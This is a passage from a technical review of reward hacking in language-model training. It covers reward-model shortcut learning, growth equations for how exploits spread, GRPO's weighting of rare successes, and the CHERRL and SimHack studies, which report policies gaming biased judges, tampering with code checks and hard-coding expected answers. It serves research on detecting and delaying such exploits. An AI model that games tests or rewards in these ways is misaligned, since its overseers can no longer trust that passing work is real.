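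r(text) = α + Σ β_τ · t(τ)

Here t(τ) is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't, and α accounts for differences between prompts. The coefficient β_τ, called the feature imprint, is how much the feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

They applied this to two versions of a small open reward model. The developers trained the earlier version on three datasets, and the later version on the same three plus Anthropic's. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. Training on relevant data therefore corrected the reward for harmlessness, but more than half of the reward for eloquence remained. The estimates depend on which features GPT-4 Turbo looked for. If eloquent replies were also more accurate, and no feature captured accuracy, the regression would attribute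 the effect of accuracy to eloquence.

The later model agreed with the human choice in 74% of pairs, up from 57%. It scored the rejected response higher in the other 26%, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. These included 8% of all pairs that the earlier model had ranked correctly. Some of this resistance may be due to errors in the labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the earlier and later models both ranked correctly, but in only 34% of the pairs that both ranked incorrectly.

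### Training on only part of each response

Reward models can also do well when trained on only the start of each response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in every training pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens. They then trained reward models from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested them on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench2.

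| Training data | Whole responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |

With half of each response, overall accuracy matched or nearly matched the original on all three datasets, but some categories changed more. With half of each Skywork response, accuracy fell from 81% to 73% on chat and rose from 70% to 78% on reasoning. With half of each RLHFlow response, accuracy on reasoning rose from 60% to 84%. Qi and colleagues report one figure per setting with no spread across runs, so some of these changes could be noise.

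They found a similar pattern with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's length-corrected win rate against a standard baseline was 24.9% when trained on whole responses and 25.2% when trained on the first halves. Training on the first quarters gave 21.1%, no better than the 21.5% of the model before DPO.

Qi and colleagues conclude that current methods align mainly the first part of a response, but relying on the beginning is often reasonable. In their example, two responses disagree about whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, and each gives its answer in the first sentence. The experiment also cuts both responses by the same percentage, so the longer one stays longer and the length shortcut still works. Cutting both to the same number of tokens would have better tested whether the models had learned anything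 besides length.

The useful information may also come later in some tasks. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined where a variant of DPO placed the difference between preferred and rejected answers to maths problems. Early in training, the difference lay mostly in the middle and later parts of the answers. It then moved towards the beginning, but by the end of training it was sharply concentrated in the final part.

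### Preferences that are easy to tell apart

Why would preference training favour one feature over another? Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, give a mathematical answer for DPO. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model, but the score of a response comes from the policy itself:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

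A response scores highly if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the scale of the scores.

Im and Li studied a simple task in which a language model reads a statement and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say something like that. For each of many personality traits and beliefs, their dataset had 500 statements that matched the trait or belief and 500 that did not. They defined the distinguishability of a trait or belief as the distance between the model's average internal representations of the two groups of statements.

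The first theorem limits how far the model's output weights can move in a given number of steps. The limit is proportional to the distance between a behaviour's two groups, so a behaviour whose groups lie close together can't change the weights quickly. This upper limit doesn't prove that highly distinguishable behaviours are learned fast, but a second theorem does so for groups with little internal variation. It guarantees that the boundary between "Yes" and "No" turns towards the best direction at a minimum rate, which rises with distinguishability. A third theorem uses this result to derive a minimum accuracy.

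The proofs assume that each answer is a single word and that only the network's last layer changes, so the representations stay fixed. They also assume that the representations are not too spread out. The guarantees on direction and accuracy cover only a limited number of early steps.

When several behaviours are trained together, the more distinguishable ones also dominate the first update. Let b_i be the difference between the two group averages for behaviour i, and b̄ the average of these differences over all behaviours. The first update moves the weights in the direction of b̄, and the benefit to behaviour i is proportional to

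b̄ · b_i

Suppose two behaviours have differences at right angles, with lengths 3 and 1. The products are 4.5 and 0.5, so the first behaviour gains nine times as much from the update, although it is only three times as distinguishable. Neither number depends on which behaviour matters more to people.

Im and Li tested this on Llama-2-7B with five behaviours. The loss fell faster for the more distinguishable behaviours, both when they trained only the last layer and when they trained the whole model, a case the theorems don't cover. When they trained two behaviours together, the one with the larger product improved faster, and the difference was greater when the products were further apart. The loss also fell faster for more distinguishable behaviours in Mistral-7B.

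Distinguishability resembles availability, since both describe how easily a network can use a difference. But Im and Li compared separate behaviours, each with its own examples. They did not test a shortcut against an intended feature in the same pair of responses, although reward models are usually trained on pairs that contain both. They also warn that their results may not apply to methods other than DPO.

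Some preference data contain shortcuts that are easy to detect. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), one language model wrote the preferred responses and another wrote the rejected ones. A simple classifier used only the formatting of their answers to grade-school maths questions, such as bold type and hash marks. Given a random preferred response and a random rejected one, it ranked the preferred one higher 83% of the time in one dataset and 100% of the time in another. A model trained on the second dataset could fit those preferences without learning any maths.

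One remedy is to train on ties, which are pairs of equally good responses. The score difference for a tie should be zero, so a reward model that scores one response higher for its formatting makes an error that training can correct. According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya and colleagues showed that training on ties reduces DPO's overall reliance on shortcuts. They traced this reliance to how strongly the shortcut is associated with preferred responses on average, and to its correlation with the intended feature.

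### Two methods for reducing shortcuts

PRISM and DynaCF both change how developers train the reward model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduced PRISM, which starts with a list of suspected shortcuts and measures each one in every response. Simple rules measure response length and vocabulary variety, and GPT-4o rates features such as sycophancy from 0 to 10.

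The method then makes two changes to the Bradley-Terry loss. The first requires a slightly larger score difference when two responses have similar shortcut features, since the shortcuts can't explain the preference in those pairs. The second penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each shortcut across a batch of responses. The first change is probably weaker, because even at its maximum setting of 0.1, it raises the gradient on a pair with equal scores only from 0.50 to about 0.52.

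PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench. With the same underlying language model, an ordinary reward model scored 84.7% and the best competing method scored 87.0%. On RM-Bench, which is designed to expose reliance on style, PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while an ordinary reward model's rewards correlated strongly with length.

However, PRISM got only 46.9% on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where superficial cues are least reliable. Random guessing would get 50%, and another reward model in the comparison got 53.0%. Apparently, a reward model can have almost no overall correlation with the listed shortcuts and still rank responses badly when superficial cues are misleading. The features GPT-4o rated also included helpfulness, and penalizing its correlation with reward could remove something developers want to keep.

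Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, test the reward model's reliance on shortcuts during training. Before training, they use fixed rules to make altered versions of each preferred response, for example by removing headings, repeated sentences or overconfident phrases while keeping the content. During training, they check how much each alteration changes the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. A pair's sensitivity is the average size of this change, plus a penalty if the rejected response overtakes. The pair's weight in the loss is then

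w = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

If removing the formatting reduces the lead from 1.2 points to 0.7, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much as usual. If the lead becomes negative, the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1. Pairs therefore count for less when the reward model currently ranks them correctly because of their formatting.

DynaCF raised accuracy on the hard RM-Bench pairs from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter reward model, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on easy pairs barely changed. The smaller model improved more, but only from below chance to chance, so DynaCF seems to have stopped it from following misleading cues without giving it a reliable way to find the better answer. DynaCF added 12% to 13% overhead to training. The method depends on its rules for altering responses and doesn't examine shortcuts in rejected responses.

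### Does any study track the order of learning?

None of these studies tracks when a reward model learns length, formatting, agreement and accuracy during its first pass over the data. The bias tests by Fein and colleagues, the truncation experiments on reward models and the PRISM correlations all examine finished models, so they show which shortcuts a model learned but not when it learned them.

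Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data and recorded how confidently each model ranked every pair. For most pairs, confidence stayed near zero, so the model could hardly separate the two responses. In the pairs that the model ranked confidently and correctly, the preferred response was usually the longer one. In most of its confident mistakes, the preferred response was the shorter one. This suggests that a small number of easy pairs taught the models to rely on length. But they left out the first pass because its results were noisy, and averaged over the other four. The reward models they used for PPO had mostly finished training after one or two passes, so any early preference for length would have formed in the part they left out.

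Revel and colleagues compared two versions of a reward model trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show the order in which either version learned its features. Im and Li recorded learning speeds, but for separate behaviours under DPO.

DynaCF offers indirect evidence that reliance on shortcuts changes during training. When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed the sensitivities once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs was 38.5%, compared with 41.3% for ordinary training. Computing them once after a warm-up of 5% of the training steps gave 40.2%, and results improved steadily with more frequent updates. The researchers conclude that reliance on shortcuts emerges during training. The first result is weak evidence for this, because an untrained reward model's scores mean little. The second is more informative, because it suggests that the pairs most affected by shortcuts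 after the warm-up were not the ones most affected later.

Some of a reward model's preferences exist before reward training begins. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom". The underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward training. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that this difference was surprisingly durable over the course of training. However, they tracked preferences about values, not length or accuracy.

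The missing experiment looks feasible. Researchers could save a reward model every few hundred preference pairs during its first pass through the data and test each copy on matched responses that differ only in length, formatting, agreement or correctness. DynaCF already makes a similar measurement at every training step, so recording its results separately for each type of cue would answer part of the question.

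## Which exploits does the policy find first?

A policy can usually exploit a flawed reward in several ways. Training reinforces only responses that the policy already produces, so common behaviours with a fairly high proxy reward tend to spread first, and rarer behaviours with a higher reward overtake them later.

### A growth rule

Suppose every response to a prompt belongs to one of a few behaviours. Behaviour i has probability p_i and always earns the proxy reward r_i, and the policy's average reward is r̄. The simplest model of training is that each behaviour grows at a rate equal to its advantage:

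dp_i/dt = p_i · (r_i − r̄)

Time t measures the amount of training, scaled by the learning rate. Biologists use the same equation, called the replicator equation, to model competing populations.

The average reward affects every behaviour equally, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The logarithm of p_B/p_A changes at the constant rate r_B − r_A. Each behaviour's probability is therefore proportional to

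p_i(0) · e^(r_i · t)

and a behaviour B that starts out rarer than A but earns more overtakes it at time

t = ln( p_A(0) / p_B(0) ) / (r_B − r_A)

Suppose a policy has four behaviours. It gives good answers 30% of the time, with a proxy reward of 0.6, and padded answers 20% of the time, with a reward of 0.8. It uses a rare exploit 0.1% of the time, with a reward of 1.0. The remaining 49.9% of responses receive a reward of 0.3.

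| Time | Good answers | Padded answers | Rare exploit | All else | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 49.9% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 34.1% | 0.3% | 31.3% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 31.2% | 56.5% | 0.8% | 11.6% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 16.2% | 79.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 0.77 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 76.9% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 33.1% | 66.8% | 0.0% | 0.93 |

Padding becomes more common than good answers at time ln(0.30/0.20)/0.2, or about 2.0. The exploit becomes more common than padding at time ln(0.20/0.001)/0.2, or about 26.5. The share of good answers also rises at first, because they score above the initial average, but it peaks at 35% near time 2.6. A developer who inspected the policy at time 5 would find many padded responses and the exploit in fewer than one response in a hundred.

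The formula uses the logarithm of an exploit's rarity, so rarity delays the exploit less than one might expect. If the exploit started at 0.01%, it would overtake padding at time 38. Halving its lead in reward instead, by lowering its reward to 0.9, would delay this further, to time 53. The example has no KL penalty, which would hold back whichever behaviour had grown most.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the same sequence for single tokens. Common tokens with a high reward become more probable first, and once their growth slows, rare tokens with a higher reward can replace them. The paper treats this later stage as beneficial because the rare token may begin a better solution, but the same mathematics applies if it begins an exploit.

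### Reweighting in real models

The growth rule assumes that training changes how often the policy produces each behaviour, but not the behaviours themselves. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built a model that makes this assumption easy to check in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model imitated each character about half the time.

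The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the A questions only, after which the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, even though both sets contained the same questions under different labels. The drop most likely occurred because training selected Alice, who refuses B questions, and not because the model forgot the answers. However, the researchers had designed the two behaviours to be separate, and an ordinary model's behaviours overlap much more.

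Their mathematical analysis shows that the replicator equation holds exactly under natural gradient ascent, which scales each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. Ordinary gradient ascent has an extra factor. If η_i is the logit of behaviour i, the number that the policy converts into a probability, then

dη_i/dt = p_i · (r_i − r̄)

Under the replicator equation, the right-hand side would have no p_i. The extra factor of p_i slows the growth of rare behaviours, because they contribute little to each update.

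In the four-behaviour example, padding's logit initially rises about 120 times as fast as the exploit's. Padding still passes good answers near time 8, but the exploit takes about 30 million units of time to pass padding. As padding spreads, it reduces the exploit's share from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 10 million before the exploit begins to recover.

When two exploits both earn the highest reward available, their starting frequencies can also determine which one the policy uses more. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between their frequencies stays constant. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under ordinary gradient ascent, the more common exploit keeps increasing its lead.

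A company has tried a rule of this kind on a large model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a 501-billion-parameter language model, and gives this equation for the log-odds L of a behaviour that appears in a share π of responses:

dL/dt = 2c · g · π(1 − π)

Here g is how many standard deviations the behaviour's reward is above that of the alternatives, and c is a constant of the training setup. Ordinary gradient ascent gives this formula for two behaviours. Reflection AI measured π and g from a few dozen groups of scored responses before reinforcement learning began. It fitted c on one completed run.

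In a companion equation, the average reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within a group. Across 318 runs, the equation's predicted gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best reward among several samples. Reflection AI also reports accurately forecasting whether a change in the reward would amplify or suppress bad habits such as unnecessary formatting. The correlation covers only gains in reward and does not test whether the equation gets the order of exploits right.

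### How rare an exploit can be

These equations let every behaviour contribute a little to every update, but a real policy learns only from the responses it samples. An exploit with a probability of 0.1% appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 responses (1 − 0.999¹⁶) and in about 6.2% of groups of 64.

With 16 prompts per update and 16 responses to each, the exploit would appear after four or five updates on average. If it worked on only one prompt in a hundred, it would take about 390 updates on average. The exploit gets no reinforcement until it appears, so its onset depends partly on luck and can differ between repeated runs.

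Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured discoverability directly. The researchers asked a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They used a separate run of 100 steps for each word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
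|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

"Whisper", which 84% of the stories already contained, needed no training to pass the halfway mark.

"Forgotten" started about 50 times as common as "Tuesday" and reached half the stories more than nine times as fast. From those starting frequencies, the replicator equation predicts that "Tuesday" should take 2.6 times as long as "forgotten", and the equation for ordinary gradient ascent predicts 38 times as long. The observed ratio was between the two, so rarity slowed the word's spread more than the replicator equation predicts, but did not prevent it.

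Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity makes an exploit safe. The data support this only for exploits that initially occur in at least about one response in 600. The starting frequencies are all multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared just once in the stories used to estimate this, and its true frequency could easily be two or three times higher or lower. A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion might never appear in a realistic amount of training.

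### How GRPO amplifies rare successes

GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, because it divides each response's lead over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1 and a group has n₊ successes and n₋ failures, each success gets an advantage of

√(n₋ / n₊)

and each failure gets −√(n₊ / n₋). The table shows the effect for a group of 16.

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Advantage of each success without the division |
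|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.06 |

A lone success thus counts nearly four times as much as a success in an evenly split group. GRPO gives this extra weight to the first response that exploits a flaw in the reward, just as it does to a correct solution to a hard problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the weighting and presents it as sensible because a policy that seldom succeeds has most to learn from its successes, which is true when the success is a correct solution.

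Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a group's total update is proportional to its standard deviation under GRPO and to the square of its standard deviation under Dr. GRPO. A group with one success in 16 therefore has 48% of the influence of an evenly split group under GRPO and 23% under Dr. GRPO.

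The division also makes group size matter more. Suppose the only way to succeed is an exploit with a probability of 0.1%. Larger groups contain the exploit more often, but each occurrence is a smaller share of the group. These effects nearly cancel without the division, but with it, going from 16 responses to 64 roughly doubles the average push towards the exploit.

An exploit also benefits from the division when its lead is small. In the four-behaviour example, training eventually produces groups of fifteen padded answers, scoring 0.8 each, and one exploit, scoring 1.0. The division turns this lead of 0.2 into an advantage of 3.87, the same as if the padded answers had scored zero. If we add the division to the replicator equation and assume very large groups, the behaviours overtake one another in the same order, but the exploit overtakes padding sooner, after about seven times as long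 as padding took to overtake good answers, instead of thirteen times.

The division may also help explain why "Tuesday" spread as fast as it did. With the division, the equation for ordinary gradient ascent predicts that "Tuesday" should take about eight times as long as "forgotten", which is close to what happened. Without it, the equation predicts 38 times as long. Other parts of training, such as optimisers that rescale small gradients, could have a similar effect.

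An update based on one success is noisy as well as large. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the signal-to-noise ratio of a GRPO update rises with the number of successes in the group. When only one response succeeds, the update reinforces all of its features, including those that had nothing to do with its success.

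Some of those successes are lucky guesses. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in maths and search tasks. If a policy can work out 5% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, 83% of its correct answers are guesses. GRPO cannot distinguish these from the correct answers the policy worked out. Ratio clipping does not help, because it limits changes in probability and not the size of the advantage.

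As a remedy, Wang, Basu and colleagues gave every success the same advantage, however rare successes were in its group. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 36.6% on eight maths benchmarks, compared with 34.2% under GRPO. It did better on multiple-choice tests such as AQuA (35.4% against 29.5%) but worse on MATH-500, which has open-ended answers (53.6% against 56.6%). This pattern fits the idea that GRPO encourages guessing. However, Dr. GRPO, which removes the division, also averaged 34.2%, so removing it was not enough for the improvement.

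### Exploits of a biased judge

A secretly rewarded word has no connection with a story's quality. An AI judge's biases are harder to separate from quality, because the judge may overrate confident or well-organised answers that are also better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced CHERRL, a training environment in which researchers add a known bias to the judge and watch the policy discover it.

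CHERRL uses two judges. One scores a response against a rubric, which gives the clean score. The other checks for a chosen feature, and b is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on

proxy reward = clean score + α · b

with α set to 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

The researchers tested four biases, one at a time, on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, a set of health questions. The lexical bias rewarded certain words or phrases, such as "feel free" at the end of an answer. The tone bias rewarded blessings and other warm closings, the self-praise bias rewarded responses that praised themselves, and the format bias rewarded a rigid three-part structure.

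They dated each onset by running their test for a reward gap and a visible shortcut with twelve combinations of thresholds and taking the most frequent result. The table's range runs from the earliest result to the latest.

| Task | Bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
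| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking | – | – |
| HealthBench | Format | No hacking | – | – |

The odds ratio measures the association between the shortcut and success at the real task during the first 60 steps, where success means a clean score above 0.5. It is the odds that a successful response contains the shortcut, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. With a ratio of 0.53, if 10% of unsuccessful responses contained self-praise, about 5.6% of successful ones would.

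CHERRL argues that a policy discovers a shortcut sooner when the shortcut is more common in successful answers. This fits the growth rule, because a warm closing that tends to appear in good answers earns the bonus and is also reinforced by the reward for quality. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, which offset part of its bonus.

The evidence for this is thin, because there are only six onsets and two of them come from the same bias. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with six points, and it weakens to −0.4 without the self-praise runs. The shortcut with the highest odds ratio was the third to appear.

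The experiments with other bonus sizes are even less favourable to the CHERRL researchers' claim that shortcuts with lower odds ratios consistently take longer to discover. With α at 0.3, the HealthBench lexical run had a lower odds ratio than the VerInstruct format run (0.79 against 0.88), but its onset came earlier (step 133 against step 316). The same was true with α at 1.0, where the odds ratios were 0.87 and 0.95 and the onsets came at steps 70 and 262.

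How hard a shortcut is to produce may explain more. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to use each shortcut, it succeeded in 100% of trials for the lexical bias, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. They use this lower success rate to explain why the format shortcut spread slowly after its onset. In the other five runs that developed hacking, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset.

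A larger bonus did not overcome that difficulty. The format shortcut reached 20% of high-scoring responses at about step 170 whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The HealthBench lexical shortcut reached the same level at step 139 with α at 0.3 and at step 80 with α at 1.0. The growth rule has no term for a behaviour that the policy attempts and often gets wrong, although one could account for the failures by lowering the behaviour's average reward.

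The researchers suspect that the shortcut was too rare in the two runs without hacking. A model rarely adds a blessing when following precise instructions, or uses a rigid three-part structure when answering a medical question. They expect the policy would have found both shortcuts with much longer training. This is plausible, but the odds ratio cannot test it, because the ratio compares successful with unsuccessful responses and ignores how common the shortcut is overall.

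The last exploit to appear reduced performance the most. After training with the self-praise bias, the policy scored 36.1% on HealthBench, below its starting score of 42.8% and the 47.4% it reached without any added bias. The policies that learned the earlier tone and lexical shortcuts scored 43.2% and 44.4%. Self-praise was also the most harmful of the three biases that the policy exploited on VerInstruct.

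### Forecasting the onset

*SimHack* shows that developers can't predict when an exploit will take over during training just by measuring how often the starting model already hacks. It trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, in 325 runs under 33 training setups. A policy could pass in some environments by tampering with the check on its work, and in others by fitting only the examples it could see.

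One policy hacked more often than another before training but took longer to reach onset, the training step at which half its responses were hacks. Onset for a single starting policy also changed when the researchers varied the prompt order, the learning rate or the number of responses per prompt.

This doesn't contradict Prime Intellect's results. Prime Intellect varied the starting frequency of a word and held the model, the prompt and the reward fixed, whereas the SimHack comparisons changed several things at once.

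The growth rule suggests another reason. In these environments, a working hack and a correct solution earn the same reward, so their ratio stays fixed as both displace failed attempts. If a policy initially hacks a problem 2% of the time and solves it 40% of the time, hacks end up as about 5% of responses under the replicator equation. If it hacks the same 2% of the time but solves the problem only 0.5% of the time, hacks end up at 80%.

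SimHack is a simulator that tracks a model's behaviours instead of its parameters. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other response. At each simulated step, it samples responses from these probabilities and weights them much as GRPO would. It then uses effects learned from real runs to adjust the probabilities for every prompt, including those it did not sample from.

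The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to forecast the larger model's onsets under eight setups that were not used in the fitting. The simulator's median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same setup. The simulator's lower error shows how much luck affects the onset in real runs. In one of the eight setups, both errors were zero, probably because no run reached onset and the researchers recorded the final step instead. Without that setup, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

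Sampling more responses per prompt tended to make hacking start earlier. The researchers attribute this to larger groups being more likely to contain a rare hack. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would add to the effect on problems the policy almost never solves.

Training on easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. It leaves the hard problems for later, when the policy has few correct solutions to compete with its hacks. The researchers designed new orderings and used the simulator to choose four of them. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these four than with four standard orderings, and accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The standard orderings included easy-first and one that put the most hackable problems first, so the gain over a random order may have been smaller.

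The dataset includes runs with KL penalty coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, but *SimHack* reports no comparison between them.

### Rewards that compete and behaviours that overlap

The growth rule gives each behaviour a fixed reward, but an exploit's advantage also depends on how much the rest of the reward varies. Prime Intellect tested this by asking Llama 3.2 1B to write short prose that met up to nine requirements, such as using only lower-case letters. The reward combined a visible score for these requirements with a hidden bonus for the word "silver".

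| Visible score | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|
| All requirements at once (almost never achieved) | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement (always achieved) | 47 |
| Any one requirement (always achieved) | 51 |
| Average over all nine | 58 |
| Average over seven | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the visible task was nearly impossible or already solved. In both cases, responses to the same prompt had almost identical visible scores, so the hidden bonus accounted for most of the difference in their total reward. When the policy could still improve at the visible task, that improvement competed with the exploit.

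A rule against the exploit could therefore encourage it. When the researchers banned the letter "v", which made "silver" a violation, the model used the word more, apparently because the ban also made the visible score harder to raise. When they told the model not to write about metals, half its responses contained "silver" by step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. The difference was smaller in a larger, 3-billion-parameter version of the model, which reached that level at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. The models are small and the bonus is contrived, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that it took twice as long to win the same hidden bonus under one visible task as under another.

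The rule also treats behaviours as separate, although they share the same network. After Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday" in the forest stories, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" rose by 12, although neither word was rewarded. The model seems to have switched to a kind of adventure story where a weekday fits. Rewarding "copper", which already suits a forest story, changed almost nothing else.

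An exploit can spread between prompts in the same way. SimHack estimates how much reinforcing a hack on one programming problem raises the hacking rate on others. In the environments that showed the policy some examples, most solutions that passed only those examples were honest attempts that were wrong. Programs that hard-coded the expected answers were much rarer, yet they came to dominate training. The three problems with the largest estimated effect on the others all produced hard-coded solutions. An average hacking rate would miss such problems, because a hack that the policy can reuse elsewhere affects training more than its frequency suggests.

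## When does the proxy reward part from the real goal?

A policy can start exploiting its proxy reward while its gold reward is still rising. In the four-behaviour example, suppose good answers have a gold reward of 0.6, padded answers 0.5, the rare exploit 0 and all other responses 0.2. Padded answers outnumber good ones from about time 2, but the average gold reward keeps rising until about time 7.5 because most padded answers replace worse responses. It rises from 0.38 to 0.50, then falls to 0.40 at time 20 and 0.17 at time 30.

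In many experiments on language models, gold reward similarly rises and then falls. In others, it levels off or falls almost immediately. Few experiments have examined what the policy learns before the peak.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fitted formulas to this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed too many measurements to pay for human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs.

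They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without any further training. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in gold reward was close to

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

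The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Under reinforcement learning the slope of the curve is α − β − β · ln d, which reaches zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain in gold reward at this peak is β · d. It falls to zero when d is e (about 2.7) times as large.

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 106 and raises the gain to 3.1, so a modest change in β greatly changes how long training remains useful.

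The slope falls from the start, so the formula doesn't identify a point where exploitation begins. The peak is only where further losses begin to outweigh further gains. The formula is also unreliable for the earliest steps, because it predicts an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

Under reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. Gold reward therefore peaked later and higher with larger reward models. Training reward models on more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the researchers found no clean formula for these effects. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence,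 though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Why does gold reward fall instead of levelling off? Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves. Optimisation then selects partly for noise, and each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold reward. If the variances are equal, half of every proxy point is real. This kind of error makes the proxy too optimistic but never turns the curve downwards. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any that the reward model learned from, where its scores no longer track quality.

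The researchers believed their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for policies that could. They ran most of the reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, which matters when comparing their results with later work.

### How later experiments changed the picture

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for the amount of data. In their model, gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward can be at most

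σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

The square root of a logarithm appears because the best of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the average, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%.

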